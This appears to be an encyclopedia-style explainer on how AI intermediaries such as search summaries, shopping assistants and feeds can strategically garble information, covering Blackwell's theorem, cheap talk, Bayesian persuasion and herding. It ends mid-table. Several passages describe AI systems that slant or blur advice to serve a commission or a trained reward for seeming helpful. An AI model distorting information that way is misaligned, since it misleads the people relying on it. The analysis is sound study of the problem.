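# Strategic distortion of information by AI intermediaries and its effect on social welfare

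## What does it mean for an AI intermediary to make information less precise?

Strategic distortion occurs when someone passing on a message makes it less clear to serve their own ends. An AI intermediary is an AI system that receives or selects information and passes it to people who then act on it. Economists measure the damage by social welfare, the total expected payoff of those people. Much of the theory was developed for human advisers and agents. Recent work applies it to language models, which now summarize search results, compare products and draft emails, and to the algorithms that order social media feeds.

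A large share of the public already gets information through AI intermediaries. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center between 17 and 23 February 2026. Sixty per cent said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they do not, and 10% were not sure. About half of adults use chatbots, about four in ten use them to search for information, and 13% use them to get news. The share who read the summaries falls from 72% among people aged 18 to 29 to 38% among those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*, 2026).

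These figures count people who have ever read a summary, so they don't show how often people read summaries or whether they act on them. A separate survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, measured how often people see summaries, whether or not they read them. In that survey, 65% reported seeing them at least sometimes, and 45% often or extremely often. The tenth of adults who cannot tell whether they have read a summary matter because the standard models assume that people know they are dealing with an intermediary and know how reliable it is.

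### Source, intermediary and receiver

For example, a new restaurant may be good or bad. The source is the evidence about it, such as reviews, menus and inspection records. The intermediary is an AI system that turns this evidence into a recommendation. The receiver is a diner who reads the recommendation and decides whether to go.

*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He et al., 2025) builds a formal model around this example. The intermediary, called a planner, does not know whether the restaurant is good. It can put more effort into a review that fits the diner's tastes, or it can send something generic. The simulations replace the restaurant with a new car and use language models for every role. One model chooses how precise the message will be, another writes it from a fact sheet about the car, and a third plays the buyer.

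The same three roles fit the systems in everyday use. For a search summary, the source is a set of web pages and the receiver is the person who typed the query. A shopping assistant stands between product data and a buyer. A feed mostly selects, showing some people's posts and burying others without rewriting them. Drafting tools are a less obvious case. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) describes a person who must choose between two styles for an email and asks an AI which one suits the occasion. She is the receiver of the advice, even though the email will go to someone else.

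### Precision and Bayes' rule

The *state* is whether the restaurant is good or bad, which the diner would like to know. Her *prior* is her belief before she reads anything, here the probability *b* that the restaurant is good. When this belief is based on everything that all diners can see, including earlier diners' choices, it is called the *public belief*. The recommendation is a *signal* with two possible values, good and bad. Its *precision* *q* is the probability that it matches the state. A signal with a precision of 1 is always right, and one with a precision of 0.5 is no more useful than a coin toss. The scale goes no lower than 0.5 because a signal that was wrong more often than right would be useful again, since she could do the opposite.

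Precision here means the chance that the diner ends up with the right reading, so it depends on whether she can use the information she gets as well as on whether that information is accurate. Arghal and colleagues point out that an intermediary can confuse someone who takes in short messages best by sending her a long, detailed article.

Bayes' rule gives the belief she should hold after the signal. It is easiest to apply using odds, the probability of good divided by the probability of bad. A good signal multiplies the odds by *q*/(1 − *q*), and a bad signal multiplies them by (1 − *q*)/*q*.

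Suppose her prior belief *b* is 0.6, which is odds of 1.5, and the signal's accuracy *q* is 0.7. A good signal raises the odds to 1.5 × 7/3 = 3.5, a belief of about 0.78, and she goes. A bad signal lowers them to 1.5 × 3/7, or about 0.64, a belief of 0.39, and she stays at home. If *q* falls to 0.55, a good signal raises her belief to 0.65 and a bad one lowers it only to 0.55, so she goes either way. In general, she follows the signal when *b* lies between 1 − *q* and *q*, and otherwise follows her prior.

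### Garbling, and why one person never gains from it

Start with a recommendation of precision 0.9 and, before the diner sees it, reverse it at random one time in four. It now matches the state with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. Economists call this garbling, or in the informal phrase of *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021), "adding noise". *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives the general definition. For each original message *d*, fix the probabilities κ(*d*, *d*′) of replacing it with each possible new message *d*′. If σ(*d*|*s*) is the probability of message *d* in state *s*, the new signal is

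σ′(*d*′|*s*) = Σ κ(*d*, *d*′) σ(*d*|*s*), summing over *d*.

Because κ does not depend on *s*, whoever replaces the message uses no information about the restaurant beyond what the original message contains. The new message therefore cannot contain anything about the restaurant that the original lacked.

The mathematician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that a person deciding alone never does better with the garbled signal than with the original. If the diner has worked out the best way to use the signal of precision 0.7 and receives the one of precision 0.9 instead, she can reverse it at random one time in four and carry out the same plan, with the same results on average. The better signal therefore lets her do at least as well, and she can usually do better by not reversing it. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains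 that the result holds for every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever her prior and her losses from each mistake. The converse is also true, but harder to prove. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows that if a second signal is not a garbling of the first, there is some decision and some prior for which the second is strictly better.

Among two-valued signals that err equally often in both directions, a less precise signal is always a garbling of a more precise one. Other signals cannot always be ranked this way. For example, one reviewer might recommend every good restaurant and half of the bad ones, while another recommends half of the good ones and none of the bad ones. Neither reviewer's recommendations are a garbling of the other's, and which reviewer a diner should prefer depends on whether she minds a bad meal more than missing a good one.

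Blackwell's result also compares signals at the same cost. In the email example of Immorlica and colleagues, the right style gains the writer 5 and the wrong one loses her 10, with both styles equally likely to be right beforehand. She can think the matter through, which reveals the right style for certain but costs 4, leaving her with 1. Or she can ask the AI, whose signal has precision 0.9, at a cost of 1. That gives her an expected 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 2.5. She does better with the less precise signal because it costs less, so a fall in precision after people turn to AI is not by itself evidence of harm. This is consistent with Blackwell's result, since at equal cost she would prefer the perfect signal.

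### Vagueness, lies, omissions and slant

Lower precision is a narrow kind of distortion. In the model of Arghal and colleagues the intermediary cannot falsify, censor or cherry-pick, and its signals err equally often in both directions. Three other practices are more familiar:

- *Lying*: the system has evidence that the restaurant is bad and sends a message that it is good.
- *Selective omission*: the system leaves out the failed hygiene inspection, and every remaining sentence is true.
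- *Slant*: the errors run mostly one way. If an intermediary starts from the 0.9 signal, passes on every good reading and turns half of the bad readings into good ones, then 95% of good restaurants get a good recommendation, and so do 55% of bad ones.

Formally, all of these are garblings too, provided that the rule for changing the message depends only on what the source supplied. A diner who knows the rule can allow for it, and Blackwell's result applies to her as before. The mathematics therefore separates vagueness from lying less sharply than ordinary morality does. In practice, the two differ in the direction of the errors and in their effect on people who do not know the rule. Someone who takes the slanted recommendation at face value will trust a good reading too much.

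An AI can slant information without making false statements or favoring any particular action by the receiver. Immorlica and colleagues consider an AI that advises on two similar products and is rewarded in training for seeming helpful during the conversation. It may dwell on surprising but unrepresentative features of a product, good or bad. In their numerical example, a rational user gains nothing from the AI, even though all the information it provides is accurate.

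A loss of precision counts as *strategic distortion* when it occurs because it serves an objective of the intermediary or its owner, such as the system's reward for seeming helpful. The term applies whether or not a language model has intentions. The clearest case is a *biased* intermediary, whose objective is that people go to the restaurant whatever its quality, perhaps because the restaurant pays a commission. An *altruistic* intermediary's objective is that each person make the choice that is right for her. The natural benchmark for both is *baseline precision*, which is how precise the intermediary's message is if it makes no effort to change that precision.

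*Accidental distortion* is a loss of precision that serves no one's objective. An AI system may drop a qualification or misread a page when it summarizes. In June 2026 the Munich Regional Court held Google liable, in a preliminary ruling, for false statements in its AI Overviews. CounterPunch, a second-hand source, reports that the court attributed the statements to a misinterpretation of material on the internet. This makes the error look accidental, but a ruling on liability does not determine motive.

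A diner who receives a signal of precision 0.7 instead of 0.9 is affected the same way whether the system lost the precision accidentally or strategically, but anyone trying to fix the problem needs to know which it was. When the system's objective changes, accidental errors should stay roughly where they are, while strategic errors should shift with it and concentrate where distortion serves the objective. A test therefore has to vary the objective and hold the rest of the task constant, because a count of errors alone cannot distinguish the two.

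### Counting the loss

Arghal and colleagues give each person a payoff of 0 for the right choice and −*C* for the wrong one. Going to a bad restaurant and missing a good one cost the same, which is a fair approximation for dinner and a poor one for medicine. The diner has three options. If she follows the signal, she errs with probability 1 − *q*. If she always goes, she errs when the restaurant is bad, with probability 1 − *b*; if she always stays at home, she errs with probability *b*. She picks the option with the least error, so her expected loss is

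*C* × min(*b*, 1 − *b*, 1 − *q*).

With *b* = 0.6 and *C* = 1, the three levels of precision used so far give the following results. The last two columns split the expected loss by the true state.

| Precision | What the diner does | Expected loss | Loss if the restaurant is good | Loss if it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | follows the signal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | follows the signal | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
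| 0.55 | always goes | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The diner's expected loss stops growing once precision falls below 0.6, because she then ignores the recommendation and further garbling cannot hurt her. Her prior limits the loss, and that limit depends on how sure she was to begin with. At *b* = 0.5, any drop in precision increases her expected loss. At *b* = 0.95, she would ignore even a signal of precision 0.9, so an intermediary could reduce it to pure noise without hurting her.

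The ceiling on her loss holds only if she knows the signal's precision, as everyone does in this model. If she believes the precision is 0.9 when it is actually 0.55, she follows the signal and errs with probability 0.45, which is worse than having no recommendation. When the garbling is hidden, her loss keeps growing as precision falls to 0.5.

The two right-hand columns matter for interpreting the published results. When precision falls from 0.7 to 0.55, the expected loss rises from 0.3 to 0.4. If the restaurant is bad, the loss rises from 0.3 to 1. If it is good, the loss falls to zero, because the diner now goes for certain and is right to. The expected loss is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by 0.6 for good and 0.4 for bad, and it measures how much harm the garbling does before anyone knows the state. The bad-state loss measures the harm only in cases where the intermediary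 pushes people the wrong way.

Social welfare is the sum of these payoffs over everyone who acts. Arghal and colleagues discount later people's payoffs and exclude the intermediary's own costs and gains. If 1,000 diners each have their own signal and can't see what the others do, about 300 of them choose wrongly at precision 0.7, whatever the state. At 0.55 all 1,000 go, so either nobody is wrong or everybody is, and the average number wrong is 400. If the diners can watch one another, they may all make the same choice at higher levels of precision too. Arghal and colleagues fix the state as bad when they compare welfare across their simulations, so their percentages are losses of the kind in the last column, and the average harm over both states would be smaller.

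## Why would an intermediary make its information vaguer instead of lying?

An assistant that earns a commission from a restaurant could tell every diner that the restaurant is good. Diners who take the message at face value would go. Diners who know about the commission would keep their prior beliefs and plans, because the assistant would send the same message if the restaurant were bad. To influence them, the assistant must sometimes send a message that loses it a sale. How much it reveals depends on whether it can commit to a rule before it learns if the restaurant is good.

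### Advice that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser who knows the state of the world and can send any message at no cost. The receiver cannot check the message, and neither side can make a binding promise. Economists call this cheap talk.

In the standard numerical case, the right action is a number ω between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver chooses an action *a* and loses (*a* − ω)². The adviser loses (*a* − ω − *b*)², so it does best when the action exceeds ω by *b*, its bias, which both sides know.

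Suppose a shopping assistant knows how much a buyer should spend on a bicycle, anywhere from nothing to $1,000. Its objective is to get her to spend $100 more than that, so *b* is 0.1 in thousands of dollars. If she believed exact figures, the assistant would say $600 when the right amount was $500. She knows this, so she subtracts $100. But then the assistant does better by saying $700. However much she subtracts, the assistant gains by adding another $100, so she can't trust any exact figure.

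A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the assistant can say only "up to $300" or "more than $300", and she responds by spending the midpoint of the range, $150 or $650. If the right amount is $250, the assistant's target is $350, which is closer to $150, so it does best by truthfully sending the low message. If the right amount is $350, its target is $450, which is closer to $650, so it again does best by telling the truth. At exactly $300, its target is $400, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either message.

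The dividing line must be placed so that the assistant has no reason to send the wrong message. If it were at $500, she would spend $250 after the low message and $750 after the high one. With a right amount of $450, the assistant would want her to spend $550, which is closer to $750 than to $250, so it would falsely send the high message. To prevent this, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, here $400. Two ranges of $300 and $700 meet the condition. Three do not fit, because even if the lowest had no length, the other two would need $400 and $800. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the general condition, with *b* as a fraction of the full range: *j* different messages are possible only if *b* is below 1/(2*j*(*j* − 1)). The limit is 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four, so an adviser with a bias of 1/4 or more can convey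 nothing.

A range of length ℓ comes up with probability ℓ and leaves the buyer with an average squared error of ℓ²/12. Her expected loss is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, which also equals 1/48 + *b*². Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) get the same figure for this case in *Noisy talk*. With no information, she would spend $500 every time and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The table repeats the calculation for other biases. The typical error is the square root of the expected loss, converted back into dollars.

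| Bias | Most messages possible | Buyer's expected loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 7 | 0.003 | $57 |
| $40 | 4 | 0.013 | $115 |
| $80 | 3 | 0.026 | $162 |
| $100 | 2 | 0.031 | $176 |
| $250 or more | 1 | 0.083 | $289 |

Even a $10 bias leaves the buyer with a typical error nearly six times that size. These errors are also best cases, because there is always another equilibrium in which the assistant's messages mean nothing and the buyer ignores them. Crawford and Sobel show that, before the adviser learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages.

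The assistant loses from the vagueness too. Its expected loss is always *b*² more than hers, so about 0.041 at a bias of $100. Both would do better if the assistant could make a promise to tell the exact truth that she could rely on, because its loss would fall to 0.01 and hers to zero. Without such a promise, each vague message is the assistant's best choice when it sends it.

A gullible buyer does better here than a wary one. If she believed the assistant's inflated figures, she would spend $100 too much every time, and her loss would be 0.01 instead of 0.031. This depends on the assistant's objective staying close to her interests. If the assistant wanted her to spend as much as possible, it would report $1,000 every time, and she would lose far more by believing it than by ignoring it.

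Language models do not necessarily make their messages vaguer in this way. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the adviser's role, and they mostly stated the right number plus their bias. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth.

### A rule fixed in advance

The result changes when the sender can commit. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a sender and a receiver who both start without knowing the state. The sender chooses a test and cannot hide or alter its finding. The receiver sees the finding and how the test works. The main example is a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to run before a judge decides. The example's numbers also work for a seller and a buyer.

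Suppose that 30% of products are good. The buyer buys a product only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad, and the seller earns the same from every sale. Without information, the buyer never buys, which is the right decision for 70% of products. With full information, she buys only the 30% that are good, so her decision is always right.

The seller can sell more than 30% of the products with a less accurate test. If the test passes every good product and a share *x* of the bad ones, good products that pass make up 0.3 of the total and bad ones that pass make up 0.7*x*. The buyer buys after a pass as long as 0.7*x* is no greater than 0.3, so the seller sets *x* to 3/7. Now 60% of products pass, half of them good and half bad, and she buys them all. She is right about the 30% that are good and the 40% that fail, or 70% in total, which is the same as if she had no information, so all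 the benefit of the test goes to the seller.

Two features of this test explain why it works. First, a product that fails is certainly bad. Failing a good product would lose a sale and gain the seller nothing. Second, a product that passes leaves the buyer only just willing to buy. A more convincing pass would be wasted, because the seller could let through more bad products and still make every sale. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she buys when she is exactly indifferent. A seller who doubted this could fail a few more bad products.)

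The seller gains from a vague test only because it must report the result honestly. If the seller could relabel a failure as a pass, it would always do so. The buyer would know this, so she would learn nothing from a pass, and sales would fall to zero.

This test errs in only one direction. Suppose the seller must instead use a signal that errs equally often in both directions, like those in the model of Arghal and colleagues. At a prior of 0.3, the buyer follows a signal only if its precision *q* is at least 0.7. The share of products that get a good signal is 0.3*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*), which falls as *q* rises, so the seller chooses a precision of exactly 0.7 and sells 42% of products. The buyer is again right 70% of the time. If 60% of products were good, however, she would buy without any advice, and the seller's best choice would be to keep precision below 0.6 so that a bad signal would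 not stop her from buying. The same biased seller therefore chooses a precision of 0.7 in one market and keeps it below 0.6 in the other, depending only on what buyers already believe.

Closer interests do not always make information clearer. A smaller bias allows more messages in cheap talk, but it can make information vaguer when the seller commits in advance to a rule for passing products. If the buyer were willing to buy at a 40% chance of a good product, her interests would be closer to the seller's, but the seller could pass 75% of products instead of 60%. More bad products would pass, so the buyer would learn less from a pass.

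Vagueness works here because the buyer's choice flips at a threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a politician who can set a policy anywhere on a scale and a lobbyist who pays for a study. The lobbyist does best with a study that reveals everything if its preferred policy moves by more than half as much as the right policy does, and with no study at all if it moves by less. They point out that industry-funded studies nevertheless often seem to favor the industry. This may mean that the audience is not fully rational, or that lobbyists can distort the results afterwards.

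The buyer does worse than she would with full information, because she is right 70% of the time instead of always. But she does no worse than she would with no information, and neither does any other rational receiver who knows the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if real persuasion systematically harms people, limited rationality may be the reason.

It is unclear which of the two models fits AI systems better. Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue for cheap talk, because a language model gives its advice after seeing the relevant facts and cannot commit to a rule that outsiders can verify. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026) instead models a platform that knows the quality of a product and commits to a recommendation rule. A ranking algorithm's rule is indeed fixed before any particular product comes up. But commitment in Kamenica and Gentzkow's sense also requires the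 buyer to know the rule, and few users can inspect one. If the buyer wrongly believes that the seller's test is accurate, lying works better for the seller than vagueness, because the seller can pass every product and she will buy them all. She is then right only 30% of the time, much worse than with no test.

Buyers who can check a product for themselves are better off. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* studies consumers who can spend attention to learn a product's true quality, with some needing more attention than others. In the seller's test above, only half the products that pass are good. If the effort of a perfect check is a tenth as bad for the buyer as a wrong choice, she will check every product that passes and buy only the good ones, so sales fall back to 30%. To keep her from checking, the seller must ensure that 90% of the products that pass are good. Only a third of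 products then pass, and she chooses correctly about 97% of the time without checking. When checking is hard, as it is for most medical or legal questions, she has much less protection.

### Information that passes through several hands

A review site's ratings may reach a diner through a search engine and then an AI assistant, each with its own objective. *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022) extends the commitment model to such chains. Only the sender at the start observes the state, and it publicly commits to a rule for what to send. The first mediator sees this rule and commits to its own, and so on down the chain. Mediators can garble the information they receive but cannot add to it, and the receiver knows all the rules.

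Adding one mediator never benefits the sender, because it takes away some of the sender's options without adding any. Whatever the diner learns through the mediator is a garbled version of what the sender knows, and the sender could have sent the diner that version directly.

The diner, however, may gain from the mediator. In one of the paper's examples, the prior is 0.5, and a sender who speaks to her directly would leave her with a belief of either 0.2 or 0.8. A mediator would garble these messages further to suit its own objective. To prevent this, the sender changes the lower belief to 0.14 and keeps the higher one at 0.8, which gives her more information than the sender would like. The original signal is a garbling of the new one, so by Blackwell's result she does at least as well as she would without the mediator.

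A second mediator can recover some of what the sender loses to the first, though it can never leave the sender better off than direct communication would. In another of the paper's examples, again with a prior of 0.5, the sender does best if the diner learns the truth. The first mediator alone would blur the message, so that one time in three the diner would be certain the restaurant was good, and otherwise she would put the chance at 25%. If going to a bad restaurant and skipping a good one were equally bad for her, she would choose wrongly one time in six.

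Suppose there is also a second mediator, which gets nothing when the diner's belief is 25%. If it received the blurred message, it would garble it again, and the first mediator would get less than if it had passed on the truth. The second mediator leaves a message alone only if it makes the diner nearly certain. The first mediator anticipates this and does best by passing everything on unchanged. The second does the same, so the diner learns the truth, even though either mediator would garble some messages if it had the chance.

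This depends on each mediator seeing the rules chosen before its own and foreseeing how later mediators will respond. Arieli and colleagues mention a version by Kosenko in which the sender and the mediator choose at the same time, and there is always an equilibrium in which no information gets through. Companies that adjust their ranking and summarizing systems without seeing one another's rules are probably closer to Kosenko's version.

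### When someone pays the intermediary

An intermediary may care only about its fee, not about what the receiver does. A certifier, for example, tests products and charges sellers for certificates. According to the summary in *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (2026), Lizzeri showed in 1999 that when sellers know their own quality, a certifier can take almost all the surplus while revealing almost nothing.

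In a simple case, products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely. Sellers know what their own products are worth, but buyers don't. Without a certifier, every product sells for the average value of $50. A certifier then commits to charging just under $50 for a certificate that shows only that the seller has paid. If buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, every seller pays, even one whose product is worthless. Since every product has a certificate, buyers learn nothing and still pay $50. Buyers break even on average, while sellers hand nearly all their revenue to the certifier. A shopping platform that charged sellers for a "verified" badge could be in the same position if its users came to distrust products without one.

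The example relies on buyers thinking the worst of uncertified sellers. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) studies how much an intermediary can earn without expectations that favor it. In the model, an asset's owner can buy evidence about it and choose whether to show that evidence to the market before selling. Even when the other parties behave in the way that is worst for the intermediary, it captures a significant part of the surplus from trade by producing noisy evidence and setting its fees carefully. The noise is profitable because of how the intermediary charges for information, so an intermediary can have a reason to be vague in this way even if it has no interest in which product people buy.

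A different problem arises when the intermediary favors one seller. *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) considers sellers who set their offers knowing that consumers rely on biased advice to choose between them. If a seller earns more per customer by offering a worse deal, such as a higher price, the favored seller makes its offer worse and consumers lose. If a better deal also raises what the seller earns per customer, the extra customers give the favored seller more reason to improve its offer, and consumers can end up better off than with neutral advice. Evidence that an assistant favors one seller is therefore not enough to show that its users are worse off.

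A larger bias does not always harm buyers more. In *Information Intermediaries in Monopolistic Screening* (2026), an intermediary wants to help the buyer but leans toward high-quality products. The seller posts its range of products before the intermediary informs the buyer. Buyers do better with a very small bias than with an extreme one, but when two biases are close in size, they sometimes do better with the larger.

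### When the paid intermediary helps the receiver

Boleslavsky and Kolb (2025), in *The Design and Price of Influence*, study a sender who has to buy influence from a monopolist intermediary. Suppose a regulator can back solar power, back nuclear power or wait. Nobody knows which technology is better, but everyone puts the chance that nuclear is better at 0.3. The regulator backs solar if that chance falls to 0.2, backs nuclear if it rises to 0.8, and otherwise waits. A lobby group wants one of the two backed, and only the group knows which one and how strongly it cares. The group cannot run studies itself, but the intermediary can, and it commits to a list of studies and prices. The regulator sees the design and result of whichever study the group buys.

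If the group could design its own study, it would follow the same logic as Kamenica and Gentzkow's seller. A group that leaned toward solar would choose a study that lowered the chance that nuclear is better to 0.2 in 87.5% of cases and proved nuclear better in the other 12.5%. The regulator is indifferent between solar and waiting at 0.2, so it gains only when the study proves nuclear better. The study is worth 0.025 to the regulator in the model's payoff units. A group that leaned toward nuclear would choose a study that raised the chance to 0.8 in 37.5% of cases and proved solar better in the other 62.5%. That study is worth 0.125 to the regulator because it produces proof much more often.

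The intermediary's list includes both of these studies and a third, which leads to solar and nuclear equally often and otherwise leaves the regulator waiting. Suppose that groups are spread evenly from wholly pro-solar to wholly pro-nuclear, and divide them into four equal parts. The model then gives these values to the regulator:

| Group | Study if the group designs it | Study bought from the intermediary |
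|---|---|---|
| Strongly pro-solar | solar study, 0.025 | solar study, 0.025 |
| Mildly pro-solar | solar study, 0.025 | nuclear study, 0.125 |
| Mildly pro-nuclear | nuclear study, 0.125 | nuclear study, 0.125 |
| Strongly pro-nuclear | nuclear study, 0.125 | third study, 0.05 |
| Average | 0.075 | 0.081 |

In the second row, groups that mildly prefer solar pay for the study most likely to produce a decision for nuclear. Strongly pro-solar groups will pay the most for the solar study, but if the intermediary sold it cheaply to the milder groups, the strong ones would pay the low price too. It therefore keeps the solar study expensive and sells the milder groups a different study that the strong ones want less. The regulator benefits by accident because the nuclear study is more informative, but it loses in the fourth row, where the third study replaces a more informative one.

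The average gain is small and depends on how the groups are spread. Boleslavsky and Kolb claim only that moving to direct communication may reduce the receiver's welfare. The intermediary's control over the study's design also matters. In their variant where the sender designs the study and the intermediary can only charge for access to the receiver, the quality of the information can fall and the receiver can end up worse off.

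## How can a small loss of precision mislead many people in turn?

A diner who reads a recommendation can often also see how full the restaurant is. Other diners' choices are informative because those diners had recommendations of their own. But others can learn from a diner's choice only if she would have chosen differently after a different recommendation. If an intermediary makes her recommendation slightly too weak to act on, later diners learn nothing from her choice, and their own choices can become uninformative in the same way.

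### How a herd forms

Herds can form without any intermediary. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who choose in turn between two neighboring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also receives a private signal, and all the signals are equally reliable. People can see which restaurant earlier people chose, but not their signals.

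Suppose that 99 of the signals favor B, but the one person with a signal for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person works out that the first had a signal for A. The second person's own signal favors B, so the two signals cancel out, and the initial 51% leads her to choose A. She would have gone to A with either signal, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision as she did. All 100 people end up at A, although their signals together make it almost certain that B is better.

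The second person makes the best choice she can with what she knows. But if she had followed her own signal, the third person would have known of one signal for each restaurant, and would have chosen B if her own signal also favored B. Banerjee calls this loss to later people a herd externality. It can be so large that people who did not yet know their place in line would all agree to keep the first few from seeing earlier choices. Suppose both restaurants are equally likely to be better and signals have a precision of 0.7. If the first 20 diners chose without seeing one another's choices, the 21st could learn from 20 independent choices and would choose the worse restaurant only about 3% of the time.

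Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) reached the same result independently in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An informational cascade starts when a person's best choice no longer depends on her own signal. In their simplest case, a restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad, and a person who is indifferent tosses a coin. If the first two diners both go, the third and everyone after her also go, whatever their own signals. If the first two split, their choices cancel out and the third diner faces the same decision as the first. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is below 0.1%.

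At a precision of 0.7, the herd settles on the wrong choice about 25% of the time, while a diner who had only her own signal would be wrong 30% of the time. The corresponding figures are 37% and 40% at a precision of 0.6, and 6% and 10% at 0.9. On average, then, people do slightly better by joining the herd than by acting alone, but herding leaves many signals unused. If 99 diners could pool signals of precision 0.7 and go with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in 10,000.

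The waste arises because people see others' choices but not the reasons for them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that if people could also see earlier signals, they would still end up acting alike, but they would settle on the right choice because the evidence would keep growing. When they see only choices, the evidence stops growing after the first few people. Cases in the survey that fit this pattern include patients who turn down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did, and professional traders in Chicago who, in an experiment, followed other people's wrong choices over their own signals.

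A herd of a million people is therefore based on the same few signals as a herd of ten, and a little new evidence can break it. In the 1992 calculations, at a precision of 0.75, the herd is right 81% of the time after 1,000 people. This rises to 98% if a public signal of the same precision arrives ten times on average along the way.

### An intermediary that sets the precision

Arghal and colleagues start from the same line of people and add an intermediary that chooses how precise each person's signal will be. Everyone, including the intermediary, begins with the same public belief *b* that the restaurant is good. Each diner's turn then has three steps:

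1. The intermediary picks a precision *q*, and everyone sees what it is.
2. The diner receives her signal, which nobody else sees, and decides whether to go.
3. Everyone sees her decision and updates the public belief.

As before, the diner follows her signal if *b* lies between 1 − *q* and *q*, and otherwise goes by the public belief. When she follows her signal, her decision reveals it, and Bayes' rule gives the new public belief *b*′:

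- if she goes, *b*′ = *bq* / (*bq* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*))
- if she stays at home, *b*′ = *b*(1 − *q*) / (*b*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *b*)*q*)

When she ignores her signal, *b*′ = *b*. The next diner then faces the same belief, and if her signal has the same precision, she ignores it too. Choices stay informative only while *q* is at least as large as both *b* and 1 − *b*. Starting from an even belief with a precision of 0.7, for example, one diner who goes raises the belief to 0.7, and a second raises it to about 0.84. The third ignores her signal because 0.84 is more than 0.7. (Diners who are indifferent follow their signals in this model and don't toss a coin, which lowers the chance of a wrong herd from 25% to about 16%.)

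The intermediary pays a cost β for moving the precision away from the baseline *p*, and a bigger move costs more. Its payoff from each diner depends on its objective:

- altruistic: −β(*q*) − *C* × min(*b*, 1 − *b*, 1 − *q*)
- biased: −β(|*q* − *p*|) − *C* × (the probability that she stays at home)

The altruistic intermediary shares the diner's expected loss and incurs a cost only when it raises precision. The biased intermediary incurs a cost whether it raises or lowers precision, because deliberately confusing a diner also takes research into how she reads. Both add up their payoffs over all diners, discounting the payoff from each successive diner by a further factor of δ.

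The examples below use a baseline precision of 0.7, *C* = 1, δ = 0.9 and, unless otherwise stated, a cost of 0.5 per unit of precision changed. A perfect signal then costs 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and a loss of 1 on every diner forever adds up to 10 after discounting.

### What an altruistic intermediary does

The best policy for an altruistic intermediary uses three levels of precision. When the public belief *b* is close to even, the intermediary buys a perfect signal if it can afford one. The diner's choice then reveals the truth, and everyone after her can copy it at no further cost. When the belief is stronger, the intermediary may buy precision equal to the larger of *b* and 1 − *b*, which is just enough to keep the next choice informative. When the belief is stronger still, it leaves precision at the baseline, because the herd is probably right and better information is no longer worth the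 price.

In the example, a herd that forms at a belief above 0.7 has an expected total loss of 10 × (1 − *b*). The perfect signal costs 0.15 once, so it is worth buying until the belief reaches 0.985. An intermediary that ignored later diners would stop buying it at 0.85, where the current diner's chance of error falls to 0.15, and so would diners who paid for their own precision. Between 0.85 and 0.985, each diner is better off copying the crowd than paying for a perfect signal, even though later diners would gain more from that signal than it costs.

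The middle level matters only when precision is expensive. At a cost of 10 per unit of precision, a perfect signal costs 3. If the belief is 0.75, doing nothing starts a herd with an expected total loss of 2.5. Raising precision from 0.7 to 0.75 costs 0.5 and lets one more signal change the belief. A good signal raises the belief to 0.9, and a bad one lowers it to 0.5, where baseline signals are informative again. The expected total loss, including the 0.5 spent on precision, falls to about 2.

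More precise signals can reduce social welfare, though Arghal and colleagues also state that they never do. The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose the belief starts out even and every diner but the first has a signal of precision 0.7. If the first diner's precision is 0.71, everyone copies her, and all of them are wrong 29% of the time. If it is 0.69, the second diner follows her own signal, so the third has two earlier signals to go on and is wrong only 22% of the time. The diners after her do at least as well. An intermediary that could easily raise the second diner's precision to 0.71 would avoid the problem, but the problem would remain if it left her at the baseline.

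The proof of the three-level policy has a related weakness. One of its premises implies that the intermediary never does worse when the public belief starts further from even, which is false when raising precision is too expensive. If precision stays at 0.7 and the belief starts at 0.71, nobody learns anything, whereas diners who start from an even belief learn from the first few choices. The policy still holds at a cost of 0.5 per unit, because a perfect signal is better than any other signal that a diner would follow.

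### What a biased intermediary does

A biased intermediary gains from informative signals when the public belief is against it and loses from them when the belief is in its favor. Its best policy divides the possible beliefs into five ranges, which the table shows for a baseline of 0.7. Two rows cover the case where the intermediary leaves precision unchanged. The thresholds *t*₁ and *t*₂ depend on the costs and the discount factor.

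| Public belief | Precision chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to *t*₁ | baseline | Diners stay at home regardless, and changing their minds would cost too much. |
| *t*₁ to 0.3 | baseline or higher | Diners are about to give up on the restaurant for good, so one more signal is worth trying even though it will probably be bad. |
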